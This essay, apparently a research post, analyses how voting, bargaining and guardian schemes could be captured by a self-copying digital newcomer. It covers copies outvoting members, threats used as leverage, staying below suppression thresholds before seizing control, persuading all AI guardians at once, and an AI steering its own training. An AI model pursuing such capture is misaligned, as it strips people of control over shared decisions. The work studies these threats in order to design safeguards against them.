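The median, the middle report in numerical order (or the lower of the middle two if the number of reports is even), stays at 5 whatever number she gives. Using the median also gives members no reason to lie about what they want. A member who wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more, and asking for less can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The median is one example of bounded influence, which limits how far a single report can move the result. The council could instead keep the mean and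 count any report above 10 as 10, which would give the harbour 5.5 coins.

A drawback of using the median is that the process responds less to people who really do have a lot at stake. Suppose the harbour would flood the homes of four of the original nine members, who therefore say 0, while the other five say 5 without caring much. The median is still 5, whereas the mean would have fallen to about 2.8.

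The problem is worse when members report utilities instead of coins. Multiplying someone's utility function by a thousand doesn't change any choice she makes, so her behaviour can't show whether she cares a thousand times more than everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss methods that put everyone on a common scale and give them roughly equal influence. These methods mostly prevent a newcomer from gaining extra influence through very strong preferences, but they might also give a digital thermostat as much influence as a person.

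### Copies of the newcomer

If the newcomer is a piece of software, she can copy herself, and every copy can submit a report.

| Reports from the newcomer | Mean | Median | Chance that a randomly drawn report is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 8 | 473.2 | 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 528.7 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 917.8 | 1,000 | 92% |

If the members agree, the median stays at their value until the newcomer's copies outnumber them, and then it moves to hers. If a randomly drawn participant decides instead, her influence grows more gradually, but ten copies against nine members still give her a 10/19 chance of deciding. If the members disagree, she needs fewer copies to influence the median. Had they reported 1 through 9, two reports of 1,000 would have moved the median from 5 to 6, and four would have moved it to 7.

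A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody ever gains by voting more than once. Such a rule can still be captured. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) points out that a dictatorship also resists manipulation. If the council always does what its first member says, nobody gains by lying or by sending in extra ballots, but a newcomer who gets the first seat controls the fund.

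We can exclude dictatorships by requiring the rule to treat all participants alike. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, work out which rules remain when people choose a point on a line and each wants it as close as possible to her own ideal. They also require that the result never lie outside the range of the reports. Moulin had shown in 1980 that if such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie, it takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n-1$ fixed numbers. Todo and colleagues prove that it is also false-name-proof only if all the fixed numbers equal the same $\alpha$, however many people take part:

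$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \mathrm{med}(x_1, \dots, x_n, \underbrace{\alpha, \dots, \alpha}_{n-1})$$

So the rule chooses $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise chooses the report closest to $\alpha$. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019) calls this the target rule.

With $\alpha = 5$, the harbour gets 5 coins even if the newcomer makes a million copies. But with $\alpha = 100$ the harbour gets 100, and with $\alpha = 1000$ she gets the whole fund with a single vote. Whoever chooses $\alpha$ therefore has a lot of power over every later disagreement.

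Even a well-chosen $\alpha$ can become outdated. Suppose that trade picks up and all nine members now want to spend 50 coins on the harbour. If the newcomer has changed her mind and reports 5, the result stays at 5. Copies would not give her more power, because she can already block any departure from $\alpha$ by herself.

Something similar happens when the council chooses a set of projects. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) describes a result by Fioravanti and Massó for people who judge each project separately. If every set of projects is a possible outcome and nobody can gain by lying or by voting twice, then each project must need either one vote or everyone's vote to pass. The newcomer can get her harbour with only her own vote if one vote is enough, and can block the village's well if the vote must be unanimous.

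### How little such rules can respond to votes

Bonifacio and Fioravanti give a short argument that explains why these rules behave strangely. Suppose a participant casts a second vote identical to her first. If the rule is false-name-proof, this can't help her. If the rule also satisfies *participation*, meaning nobody does better by staying away, the extra vote can't hurt someone with her preferences either. So if she is never indifferent between two options, the result must stay the same.

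We can repeat this argument for any number of extra votes. It follows that the rule can respond to whether anyone holds a view, but not to how many people hold it. Nine votes for 5 and one for 1,000 must have the same effect as one vote for each. If the rule also has to treat the two options alike, it has no basis for choosing between them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule without randomness can meet all these requirements when people may rank the options in any order. (The target rule escapes because it favours $\alpha$ and because it assumes that people always prefer numbers closer to their ideal.)

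With randomness, the options aren't much better. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, shows that every rule that meets these requirements, and under which extra votes never help even if they differ from one another, works like this:

1. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random without looking at the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two of the options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it chooses that one. If they disagree, it tosses a fair coin.

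Suppose that 5 and 1,000 are the only options. The newcomer disagrees with the others, so under any of these rules she gets her way half the time. When the council drew a participant at random, ten copies gave her a chance of about 53 percent. This guard lowers that to 50 percent, and gives her the same chance when she hasn't made any copies.

If we add the option of spending nothing, the rule can choose an option that everybody thinks is worse than another. Suppose the nine members prefer 5 to 0 and 0 to 1,000, while the newcomer prefers 1,000 to 5 and 5 to 0. Even if the rule always uses the votes, it chooses 0 one time in six, because it may draw 0 and 1,000 as its pair and then toss the coin.

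### Making extra votes expensive

These results assume that an extra vote costs nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each participant vote once for free and pay $c$ for every further vote, where getting the preferred option is worth 1. If there are two options and each has at least one vote, the false-name-proof rule that responds most to the votes chooses the leading option with probability

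$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c \times \text{lead}\}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and a lead of nine votes to one, the council spends 5 coins with probability 0.9. If the newcomer casts ten votes instead of one, her chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The nine extra votes cost her 0.45, exactly as much as she gains from them. In a large electorate the rule almost always picks the option a majority prefers, because only close votes come down to chance.

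This is a much better guard than a coin toss, and probably a good one against people who open extra accounts. It is less reliable against a powerful newcomer, because $c$ measures the cost of a vote *relative to the value of winning*. If she values the fund a thousand times more than the designers assumed, or can run a copy for almost nothing, the extra votes will be worth buying. The designers could set $c$ low enough to allow for this, but then the rule becomes more like a coin toss.

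Supporters can also share the cost. Under Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against supporters who do this, the nine members in the same example get their choice with a probability of only about 0.64. In large electorates, if $c = 0.1$ and each option has the support of between one-third and two-thirds of voters, the rule goes against the majority at least 40 percent of the time.

### Majorities that vote together

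Once ten of the nineteen participants want the same thing, they can win without lying or exaggerating. A Condorcet rule chooses the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. An option that ten of nineteen voters rank first wins all of these votes, so every Condorcet rule chooses it. Thomas Cederborg argued on LessWrong that Condorcet rules therefore give complete control to a solid majority, meaning a group with more than half the votes whose members all rank the options the same way.

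The rule uses only rankings, so the ten get their option even if they barely care about it and the other nine expect it to ruin them. If the ten are copies of the newcomer, she has captured the process, because nothing the nine original members want can change the result.

She may not need copies to take control. In the council of ten, six participants could agree to settle their differences privately and then vote together. Four of the six could make the same agreement among themselves, then three of the four, then two of the three. If the last two were the newcomer and an ally, they would control all the decisions. People would probably break such agreements once they noticed what was happening, but software might be built to keep them.

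Raising the voting threshold doesn't help much. If the council requires two-thirds of the votes, the newcomer needs 18 copies instead of 10, and any group with more than a third can block a decision.

Another approach is *proportional chances voting*, under which a motion with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of passing. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour this rule for the *moral parliament*, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. As *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* explains, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that it is correct, and the delegates then bargain and vote.

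If a village seats people in the parliament instead of theories, ten copies of the newcomer have a 53 percent chance of winning, and the nine members have a 47 percent chance. A majority then has a reason to bargain with the minority, because having more than half the votes no longer guarantees victory.

But even with only one vote, the newcomer has a one in ten chance of getting the whole fund. On average the harbour gets $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1000 = 104.5$ coins, the same as under the mean, but the outcome is now an all-or-nothing gamble. If the council holds ten such votes and she never makes a copy, her chance of winning at least one is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. One win is enough for her to take over if the motion changes the voting rule, so the village shouldn't decide such motions by lot.

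In Bostrom's version, the delegates only *believe* that the result is random, and the option with the most votes always wins. This avoids the gamble and works because designers can choose what imaginary delegates believe. A commenter on the *Polymath* post sees a dilemma in deciding what the delegates should know. The problem seems worse for a real council, since a newcomer with a majority would find out that she doesn't have to bargain.

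When the council is dividing money, it can give each participant a share to spend instead of a chance to control the whole fund. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and split their donations in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each charity. If the council split its fund among its participants in a similar way, the newcomer would control 100 of every 1,000 coins and spend them all on the harbour. The nine members would control 900 and spend half a percent of these on it, so the harbour would again get 104.5 coins. The newcomer could no longer win the whole fund by luck, but with ten copies she would control more than half of it. The council also can't divide up a decision such as who writes the voting rule.

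### Threats

The council might also bargain with the newcomer. Nash bargaining, a standard model, starts from a *fallback*, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. If an outcome gives participant $i$ a utility of $u_i$, and the fallback gives her $d_i$, the solution maximises

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. (The formula also works if the bargainers are the goals of a single agent.)

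Let $y$ be the number of coins the harbour gets beyond the first 5, and suppose each of these extra coins is worth one unit to the newcomer and leaves every member one unit worse off. If the fallback is to spend 5 coins as before, any positive $y$ is worse for the members than the fallback, so the harbour gets 5 coins.

Now suppose that the newcomer threatens to destroy the other 995 coins unless they agree. The fallback now costs each member 995 units, and the solution maximises

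$$(995 - y)^9 \times y$$

This is largest at $y = 99.5$, so the harbour gets 104.5 coins, the same as under the mean. She gets this outcome without destroying anything. With ten copies, the last factor becomes $y^{10}$ and the harbour gets about 528.7 coins, which again matches the mean. Copies can therefore help her in a negotiation as well as in a vote.

The matching guard is a protected fallback. Before any bargaining, the village sets each member's fallback, $d_i$, to what that member would have had without the threat. The newcomer can then get more than 5 coins for the harbour only by offering the members something in return, and threatening to destroy the fund no longer improves her position in the calculation. She can still destroy the fund, though, so the fallback protects the members only if the village can enforce it.

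It is also hard to choose the right fallback. Letting a randomly drawn participant decide seems fair, since everyone has the same chance, but it gives a lot of power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose that life is worth 1 to an ordinary person if a decent participant decides and −100 if a hostile one does. If 1 percent of participants are hostile, the fallback is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

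An ordinary person would then accept an agreement that left her with nothing, because 0 is slightly better than the fallback. This is how the hostile 1 percent in Cederborg's earlier observation could extract everything. A ban on threats wouldn't stop them. They don't need to make any, because they really would do these things if the draw chose them.

It can also be hard to tell a threat from a refusal to help. Imagine the newcomer has maintained the village's water supply for ten years and now says she will stop unless the village builds the harbour. If the protected fallback includes her continued work, the village can force her to work for it. If the fallback doesn't include her work, her departure could be as frightening as a threat to destroy the fund. The village could reduce this problem by staying able to run the water supply itself, but that means giving up some of the benefit of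 having her there.

A protected fallback also preserves whatever advantages people started with. Villagers who own nothing have little to bargain with. Shulman and Bostrom think that weighting people by their bargaining position comes "perilously close" to might makes right, and that it doesn't help people who want the vulnerable protected even if they have no bargaining power.

Advanced AI might make agreements easier to keep. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are less sure that it would help people reach agreements, because threats and extortion may be sensible tactics for each party even when they lead to large losses overall. They suggest AI could discourage such tactics by letting parties make credible commitments. But a newcomer could use the same technology to commit to a threat.

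### Who is entitled to a say

Most of these rules depend on how many participants there are, so deciding whom to admit can matter more than deciding which rule to use. Identity checks would deal with one person who opens ten accounts. But ten running copies of a digital mind might be ten conscious beings with interests of their own, and each would pass the check.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If each one had a vote, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of taxes, welfare payments and property rights. They say a society of humans who could duplicate themselves would probably change its constitution to prevent this, for example by making each person share her vote with the copies she creates. In the village, ten copies with a tenth of a vote each would together have no more weight than the original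 newcomer. The weighted median would return to 5, and her chance in a random draw to one in ten.

However, vote-sharing requires a way to recognise copies, and the newcomer could build ten different minds that all want a harbour. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society will have to change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Real copies may also become different over time. After twenty years of separate lives, each would still have only a tenth of a vote, while a villager's grown-up child would have a whole one.

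One argument for excluding newcomers is that the households set up the process to learn what *they* want. If enough newcomers can join, the households will lose control without having changed their minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated reproduction would replace the values of existing electorates with those of whoever reproduces fastest in the short run. Defenders of exclusion can also point out that communities commonly favour their own members, and that states usually do more for their citizens than for poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom draw a further argument from some contractarian theories, that humans may claim a larger share while they have more power. That seems a poor argument for the villagers to rely on, since it would justify the newcomer's rule as soon as she became stronger than them.

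The argument that excluding newcomers wrongs them starts from two principles that Shulman and Bostrom propose. Under these principles, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, so being software or a copy is no reason to count for less. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans over such beings would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and note that people once used similar positions to justify oppression. The appeal to community doesn't clearly exclude newcomers either, because an AI that has advised the village for years may be a larger part of its life than a human stranger.

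A newcomer might also have far more at stake. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets much more well-being from the same resources than any human could. If the newcomer is one, her report of 1,000 may be honest. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish a single being whose interests outweigh a human's from a large population that outweighs humans by its numbers. The distinction matters here because capping reports would be unfair to one being with exceptional stakes, and vote-sharing would be unfair to many beings with ordinary stakes.

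Equal moral status doesn't have to mean equal voting power, though. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. This is probably the best argument for restricting newcomers' votes, because it depends on what someone did to gain votes rather than what kind of being they are. But the copies didn't choose to be created, and they would have less political power because of what their creator did.

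Compensation might make this fairer. Bostrom and Shulman think that AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public, perhaps after the most dangerous period has passed. People could save copies of early systems and compensate them later. The village could therefore count a newcomer's interests from the start and give her a vote once it had better safeguards. The weakness is that a group without votes has to trust the voters to keep their promise.

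A compromise about resources looks easier than one about control. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans the other 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

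But the humans need assurance that they will keep their share when they are far outnumbered. One suggestion from Shulman and Bostrom is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. The founders would then be filling the electorate with minds built to vote a certain way, which is what they feared the newcomer would do. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry when they ask whether there is something wrong with engineering new minds' preferences to make sure the minds consent. They compare this to genetically engineering specific dispositions into children.

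### The cost of agreement

Even if everyone deserves a say, including them all could take an enormous amount of communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies $N$ agents, human or artificial, who exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

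$$P\left(\left|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\right| \leq \varepsilon_j\right) > 1 - \delta_j$$

In words, their expected scores probably end up close together. Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method of reaching agreement must exchange at least

$$\Omega\left(M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest of the tolerances and $\Omega$ means that the cost grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. When the council goes from 10 participants to 19, $N^2$ rises from 100 to 361, so the bound becomes about 3.6 times higher. If the council considered all 245 parts of the utility function in Yudkowsky's example instead of one, the bound would be 245 times higher.

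This is a worst case, and many real disagreements would be much easier to settle. Ten identical copies would add little difficulty because they already agree with each other, although the rest of the council would have to know that they were identical. But the model assumes perfectly rational agents, reliable messages and no adversary, and Nayebi points out that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder. The agents also only have to agree on how well a state of the world scores on each objective. They could still disagree about which objectives matter most, so the council would need a way to vote or bargain.

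Agreement is possible in Nayebi's model, and he gives a method that achieves it. The number of messages it may require is at most of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the largest number of states that any objective has to cover and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure overall. The $N^7$ in the second term makes it about 89 times larger when the council grows from 10 to 19.

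Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them. This is sensible advice, but it gives the newcomer another opening. If she can persuade the council to leave quiet mornings off the list, no vote about the harbour will take them into account, and she won't have to outvote the people who care about them.

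## Coalitions, fixed rules and guardians

A limit on votes or a protected fallback helps the village only if somebody enforces it, because the newcomer has no reason to respect a rule she can break without consequences. If there is no court, police force or neighbouring state to turn to, the parts of the process have to restrain one another. They might do so because each of them gains from the arrangement, or because the founders gave some of them the job of guarding it.

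### One agent, many goals

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this idea within a single mind in *Coalitional agency*. He had argued earlier that increasingly intelligent AI systems might merge their many goals into one simple goal, such as filling the universe with some trivial pattern. An AI that valued its present goals would try to prevent this, but it couldn't just freeze them, because goals depend on concepts, and learning changes concepts. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest priority is getting his soul into heaven, until he learns that souls don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps to avoiding torture while he is alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his decisions on convoluted reasoning about what would be best if God existed after all.

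Ngo suggests treating such an agent as a coalition whose members bargain over how its goals should change. He makes three assumptions:

1. Each goal behaves like a smaller agent, or subagent, that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself.
2. The whole agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others.
3. Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect how strong each subagent's bargaining position is and how easily the subagents can make binding agreements.

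A coalition like this changes over time, but its final state depends heavily on its starting point. Early members might keep significant influence after others become far more intelligent, because they secured that influence beforehand. Ngo compares them to his childhood goals, which still affect what he does. If the households' wishes were the early members of the village's system, they might still influence it after the newcomer had become far more intelligent.

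Ngo raises an objection to each assumption. The claim that whole AI systems understand their situation is speculative, and the claim that their parts do is more so. He finds it plausible for large subagents, such as ones that correspond to a broad worldview, and less so for small ones. The second assumption fails if training changes the system without its consent. He replies that an AI might eventually influence its own training by choosing the data, by controlling what it explores or thinks about, or by persuading people to train it differently. (If so, a newcomer inside the system could use the same methods.) On the third assumption, he considers it an open question what would make an agreement binding.

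Ngo also sees a reason for optimism: greater intelligence usually brings greater resources, so respecting the wishes of earlier and simpler members takes a smaller share of them. If the households' wishes cost 1,000 coins a year and the newcomer increases the fund to a million, satisfying them takes only 0.1 percent of it. But she would still save 1,000 coins by ignoring them, so the small share helps only if she has some reason to respect their wishes. Ngo warns against wishful thinking here. One commenter supports the optimistic view with the example of the Persian and Roman empires, which were famously lenient towards local customs, but admits in a footnote that this applied to peoples who surrendered.

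One of Ngo's suggestions is more directly useful as a guard. A subagent that cares about the households could gain influence because it is *able* to warn people about the other subagents, even if it never does. An alarm might therefore improve the bargain inside the system even if the newcomer could probably disable it.

### Procedures that members have reason to follow

In later work Ngo asked what a group of expected utility maximisers would turn into if they merged. The standard answer comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions, the merged agent maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities. Say that one member wants coins spent on wells, another wants them spent on a harbour, and the fund holds 1,000 coins. If $x$ coins go to wells, the merged agent maximises

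$$w\,x + (1-w)(1000 - x)$$

When $w$ is above one half, everything goes to wells, and when it is below one half, everything goes to the harbour. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, so the smallest bribe could decide the outcome. It can't prefer an even split for the sake of fairness. Tossing a coin would be fair too, but whoever lost the toss would gain nothing by honouring it. The members could also lie about their utilities.

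Ngo therefore thinks that members should agree on *incentive-compatible* procedures, which are procedures that each member does best by following honestly. A familiar example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Since nobody can foresee every decision, it is also easier to bargain over a procedure than over what to do in each possible case. He proposes different procedures for different parts of decision-making:

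- The members settle what to believe through a prediction market, where each buys claims that it thinks are underpriced and sells those that it thinks are overpriced.
- They choose plans through an auction. The winner carries out its plan and receives the resulting reward, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects the plan to earn.
- They settle what to value by voting, because no later observation will show which values were correct.

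He conjectures that ideal bargainers would often converge on something like this arrangement. We could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the vote results as its goals.

These procedures give the newcomer less reason to lie, but they may give her more influence if she is good at predicting. Ngo cites work by Andrew Critch on agents that bet their influence on disagreements about the future. Suppose she starts with 10 percent of the influence and gives a probability of 0.9 to events that the other members give 0.6. If each member's influence grows in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, her share rises to about 56 percent after six such events occur. A malign hypothesis gains weight inside a learner in much the same way. Ngo's separation of beliefs from values therefore matters a great deal. Being right about rainfall should give the newcomer more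 say over weather forecasts, but not more votes on how to spend the fund.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, works on a closely related idea that he calls hierarchical agency. He studies cases in which it is useful to treat both a whole and its parts as agents, such as a company and its employees. He thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of these cases, much as people lacked one for conflict and cooperation before game theory. Such a theory would describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object, but allow them to have different beliefs. It would also allow one level to have goals about the other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

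This last feature matters for capture because the whole can put pressure on its parts, as well as the other way round. The village's system might learn to prefer households that are easy to satisfy, and reshape households to be that way, without any household gaining power over the rest. Kulveit hopes eventually to express mathematically what it means for a whole to be *kind* to its parts, or for its values to change in a way we would consider fair. Nobody has such a theory yet, so his work helps more with describing this danger than with preventing it.

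### What makes an agreement binding

Suppose the newcomer has promised not to touch the voting rule. Keeping the promise earns her 5 coins a year in trade with the village, while breaking it would earn her 60 coins at once and end the trade. If the agreement has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, its expected value to her is $5/0.05 = 100$ coins, so she keeps her promise. If the chance of survival falls to 90 percent, the agreement is worth only 50 coins and she breaks it. Agreements like this can last without an enforcer, but only while she needs the village. If breaking her promise gives her permanent control of the fund, she has little left to gain from trading with the households.

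Ngo looks for a reason that doesn't depend on such needs. An agent that breaks its earlier selves' commitments should ask why its later selves would keep the ones it makes. Since self-trust is so valuable, many agents might converge on keeping their word. He admits that the pressure to break old commitments could be huge, especially if they were based on bad mistakes. One common argument for keeping a promise is that the other side would have foreseen a betrayal and refused the deal, but this doesn't work when the earlier agents were too simple to predict whether their successors would comply, as they usually were.

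The argument from symmetry seems reasonable for an agent that expects to change in ways it can't control, but weak for a newcomer who can preserve her own goals. Her later selves will want what she wants, so she doesn't need to win their loyalty by being loyal to the households. The agents best at preserving their own values would therefore have the least reason to respect other agents' values.

Another solution is to build an enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem if the design worked. But the enforcer would be a powerful new agent inside the process, and the process would need protection from it as well.

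### The parliament of genes

Genes restrain one another without promises or an enforcer. Many organisms carry two copies of each gene and pass one to each offspring, and each copy usually has an even chance of being passed on. A *meiotic driver* is a gene that raises its own chance above one half. It can spread even if it harms the organism that carries it.

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the rest of the genome has kept such genes from taking over. The other genes share the harm a driver does but not its benefit, so natural selection favours any of them that suppresses it. Because they far outnumber the driver, one of them will probably do so. Leigh called them a "parliament of genes". *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* (Leigh, 1977) gives the evolution of "honest meioses", which resist drivers, as one example of how selection within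 a population can serve the group.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, test the idea with a model. They consider a gene that spreads by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. The gene distorts the trait by an amount $k$ and reaches a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of the offspring of a parent with one copy of it, instead of one half. Its carriers have fewer offspring, by a fraction $c$. The distorting gene spreads if

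$$c < t(1-c)$$

so that it gains more offspring through the biased lottery than it loses through harm. A suppressor that costs its carrier a fraction $c_{\text{sup}}$ of its offspring spreads if

$$c_{\text{sup}} < c$$

In one version of the model, $t = k$, $c = k/2$ and $c_{\text{sup}} = 0.1$. A weak distorter with $k = 0.1$ reduces its carriers' offspring by 5 percent. It survives because suppressing it would reduce offspring by 10 percent. With $k = 0.6$ the distorter's reduction is 30 percent, so the suppressor spreads, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears. The suppressor spreads when $k$ is above 0.2.

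Distorters also tend to evolve past this line. Stronger mutants replace weaker ones because they are passed to more offspring, and with these numbers the process continues until $k$ approaches 1. Scott and West conclude that distorting genes tend to cause their own demise.

New distorters keep appearing, so the organism is never entirely free of them. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of the genome that would gain from the distortion, which Scott and West call the cabal. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time from strong distorters is roughly

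$$\frac{k\,\theta}{1-\theta}$$

For a bias towards daughters in human females, they estimate that $\theta$ is about 0.04. With $k = 0.6$, the average distortion is then only 0.025. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate doesn't change this average, because it produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

Evidence from real organisms is mixed. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly for resistance to a driver that kills rival sperm, and report that suppressors were widespread. This supports Leigh's general idea more than it supports Scott and West's model, which leaves out drivers of this kind because they don't gain their advantage by distorting a trait. By contrast, *Ancient gene drives* discusses drivers that have neither taken over nor disappeared, and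 that may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

The majority may also leave the work of suppression to a few genes. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, compares suppressors on other chromosomes with those close to the driver on the same chromosome. He studies a driver that reaches a fraction $(1+\delta)/2$ of offspring and costs an organism with two copies of it a fraction $s$ of its fitness. It settles at a frequency of $p = \delta/s$. The advantage of suppressing it is then approximately

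$$p^2 s \ \text{ (nearby gene)} \qquad\qquad 2p^2(1-p)\,\delta s \ \text{ (distant gene)}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a suppressor beside the non-driving copy gains an advantage of 0.025, while a distant one gains only 0.00125. If suppression reduces fitness by 0.002, a distant suppressor can't spread. The parliament's members are in the majority, but each gains too little from suppression to offset that loss. Selection favors suppression more strongly in Scott and West's model because the suppressor protects the organism that carries it, whereas in Veller's it benefits only through the offspring. The village could have the same problem if the newcomer harmed a hundred households, each too slightly for it to investigate her.

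A suppressor can also benefit itself. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a yeast driver that poisons spores and gives an antidote only to those that inherit the driver. Another gene makes only the antidote. It weakens the driver, but it rescues only the spores that inherit the suppressor, so it gains an unfair advantage too. A guardian that protects the village from the newcomer might similarly protect only its own supporters.

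### Why the newcomer is not like a gene

The biggest difference is foresight. Distorting genes can't plan, so they evolve past the point at which suppressing them becomes advantageous. A newcomer could work out that point and stay below it. In the example above, a distorter with $k = 0.19$ escapes suppression indefinitely, and its distortion is more than seven times the average from strong distorters. The newcomer could settle for this much influence for years, then take control once nobody was able to suppress her.

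Genes also have a strong common interest that villagers may lack, because nearly all of them reproduce only if the organism does. A newcomer made of software might not depend on the village's survival. Evolution acts on whole populations over many generations, so a distorter can ruin some organisms while suppressors spread among the rest. The village has only one process, so its first serious failure might be permanent.

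Finally, Scott and West define the organism's interest as that of the majority of its genes, so a cabal can never include more than half of the genome. If the newcomer copied herself until she outnumbered the households, her interest would by the same definition become the commonwealth's, and the parliament would suppress the households as a cabal. The parliament's success in nature is evidence that a majority can enforce its interests, but it doesn't show how to keep the right majority.

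### Several guardians instead of one

Founders could entrench some rules, making them very hard to change, and appoint guardians to enforce them, rather than rely on whatever balance the members reach. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this possible on a scale where institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They take AGI to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and are less sure about preventing AI systems' goals from drifting than about storing the original goals accurately.

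They distinguish two kinds of internal rebellion. In a coup, essential supporters join the rebels or allow them to take over, as when an army stands aside. A revolt succeeds even though those supporters resist it. Replacing human soldiers and officials with AI systems aligned with the institution would prevent a coup, and a revolt would fail if the institution were much stronger than the rebels. This seems right, but it assumes that the village already knows how to build loyal guardians and that the newcomer is not one of them.

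Storing the rules is easier. An institution can keep many digital copies, compare them, and restore any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. The institution can protect computation in the same way, by repeating each part on different hardware and keeping the most common answer. For a calculation with $w$ operations, this takes on the order of $w \log w$ operations, which is practical even for very long calculations.

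A guardian can read an uncorrupted rule and still interpret it differently after learning more about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a fresh copy of the original guardian for important decisions, since it has had no chance to drift. Several copies could hear the arguments in different orders and then discuss their conclusions. A guardian that needs years of experience could work under supervisors who know less about the details but can stop it from doing anything catastrophic. If there are too many possible plans to vote on, a few systems could propose plans and a majority could decide which are safe.

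How much a majority helps depends on whether the guardians fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each has a probability of 0.1 of approving the newcomer's attempt to change the voting rule. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three approve it is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

If the guardians are identical copies that see the same evidence and respond in the same way, either all of them approve or none do. The majority then fails with probability 0.1, the same as a single guardian.

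Partial dependence also makes a majority failure much more likely. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance of a flaw that makes all five guardians fail together. Otherwise they fail independently, and each one's total chance of failure is still 0.1. The majority then fails with a probability of about 0.016, nearly twice the figure for fully independent guardians. Adding a thousand more guardians with the same flaw would not bring this below 0.01.

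Finnveden and colleagues say that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor that hits the whole computer. A newcomer resembles the meteor more than the faults, because she can search for an argument that works on every guardian at once. Guardians can also influence one another, so the first one she persuades might help her persuade the rest. Even if the guardians are fully independent, a newcomer who can make a hundred separate attempts, each with a 0.0086 chance of success, has about a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

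Using different kinds of guardian would make them less likely to share a flaw. The village could combine an AI system trained on the households' votes, another trained on its legal history, and some human members, and prevent them from discussing a case before they vote. This would be more expensive than making copies, and it would be hard to know how independent the guardians were.

### Sanctions and their limits

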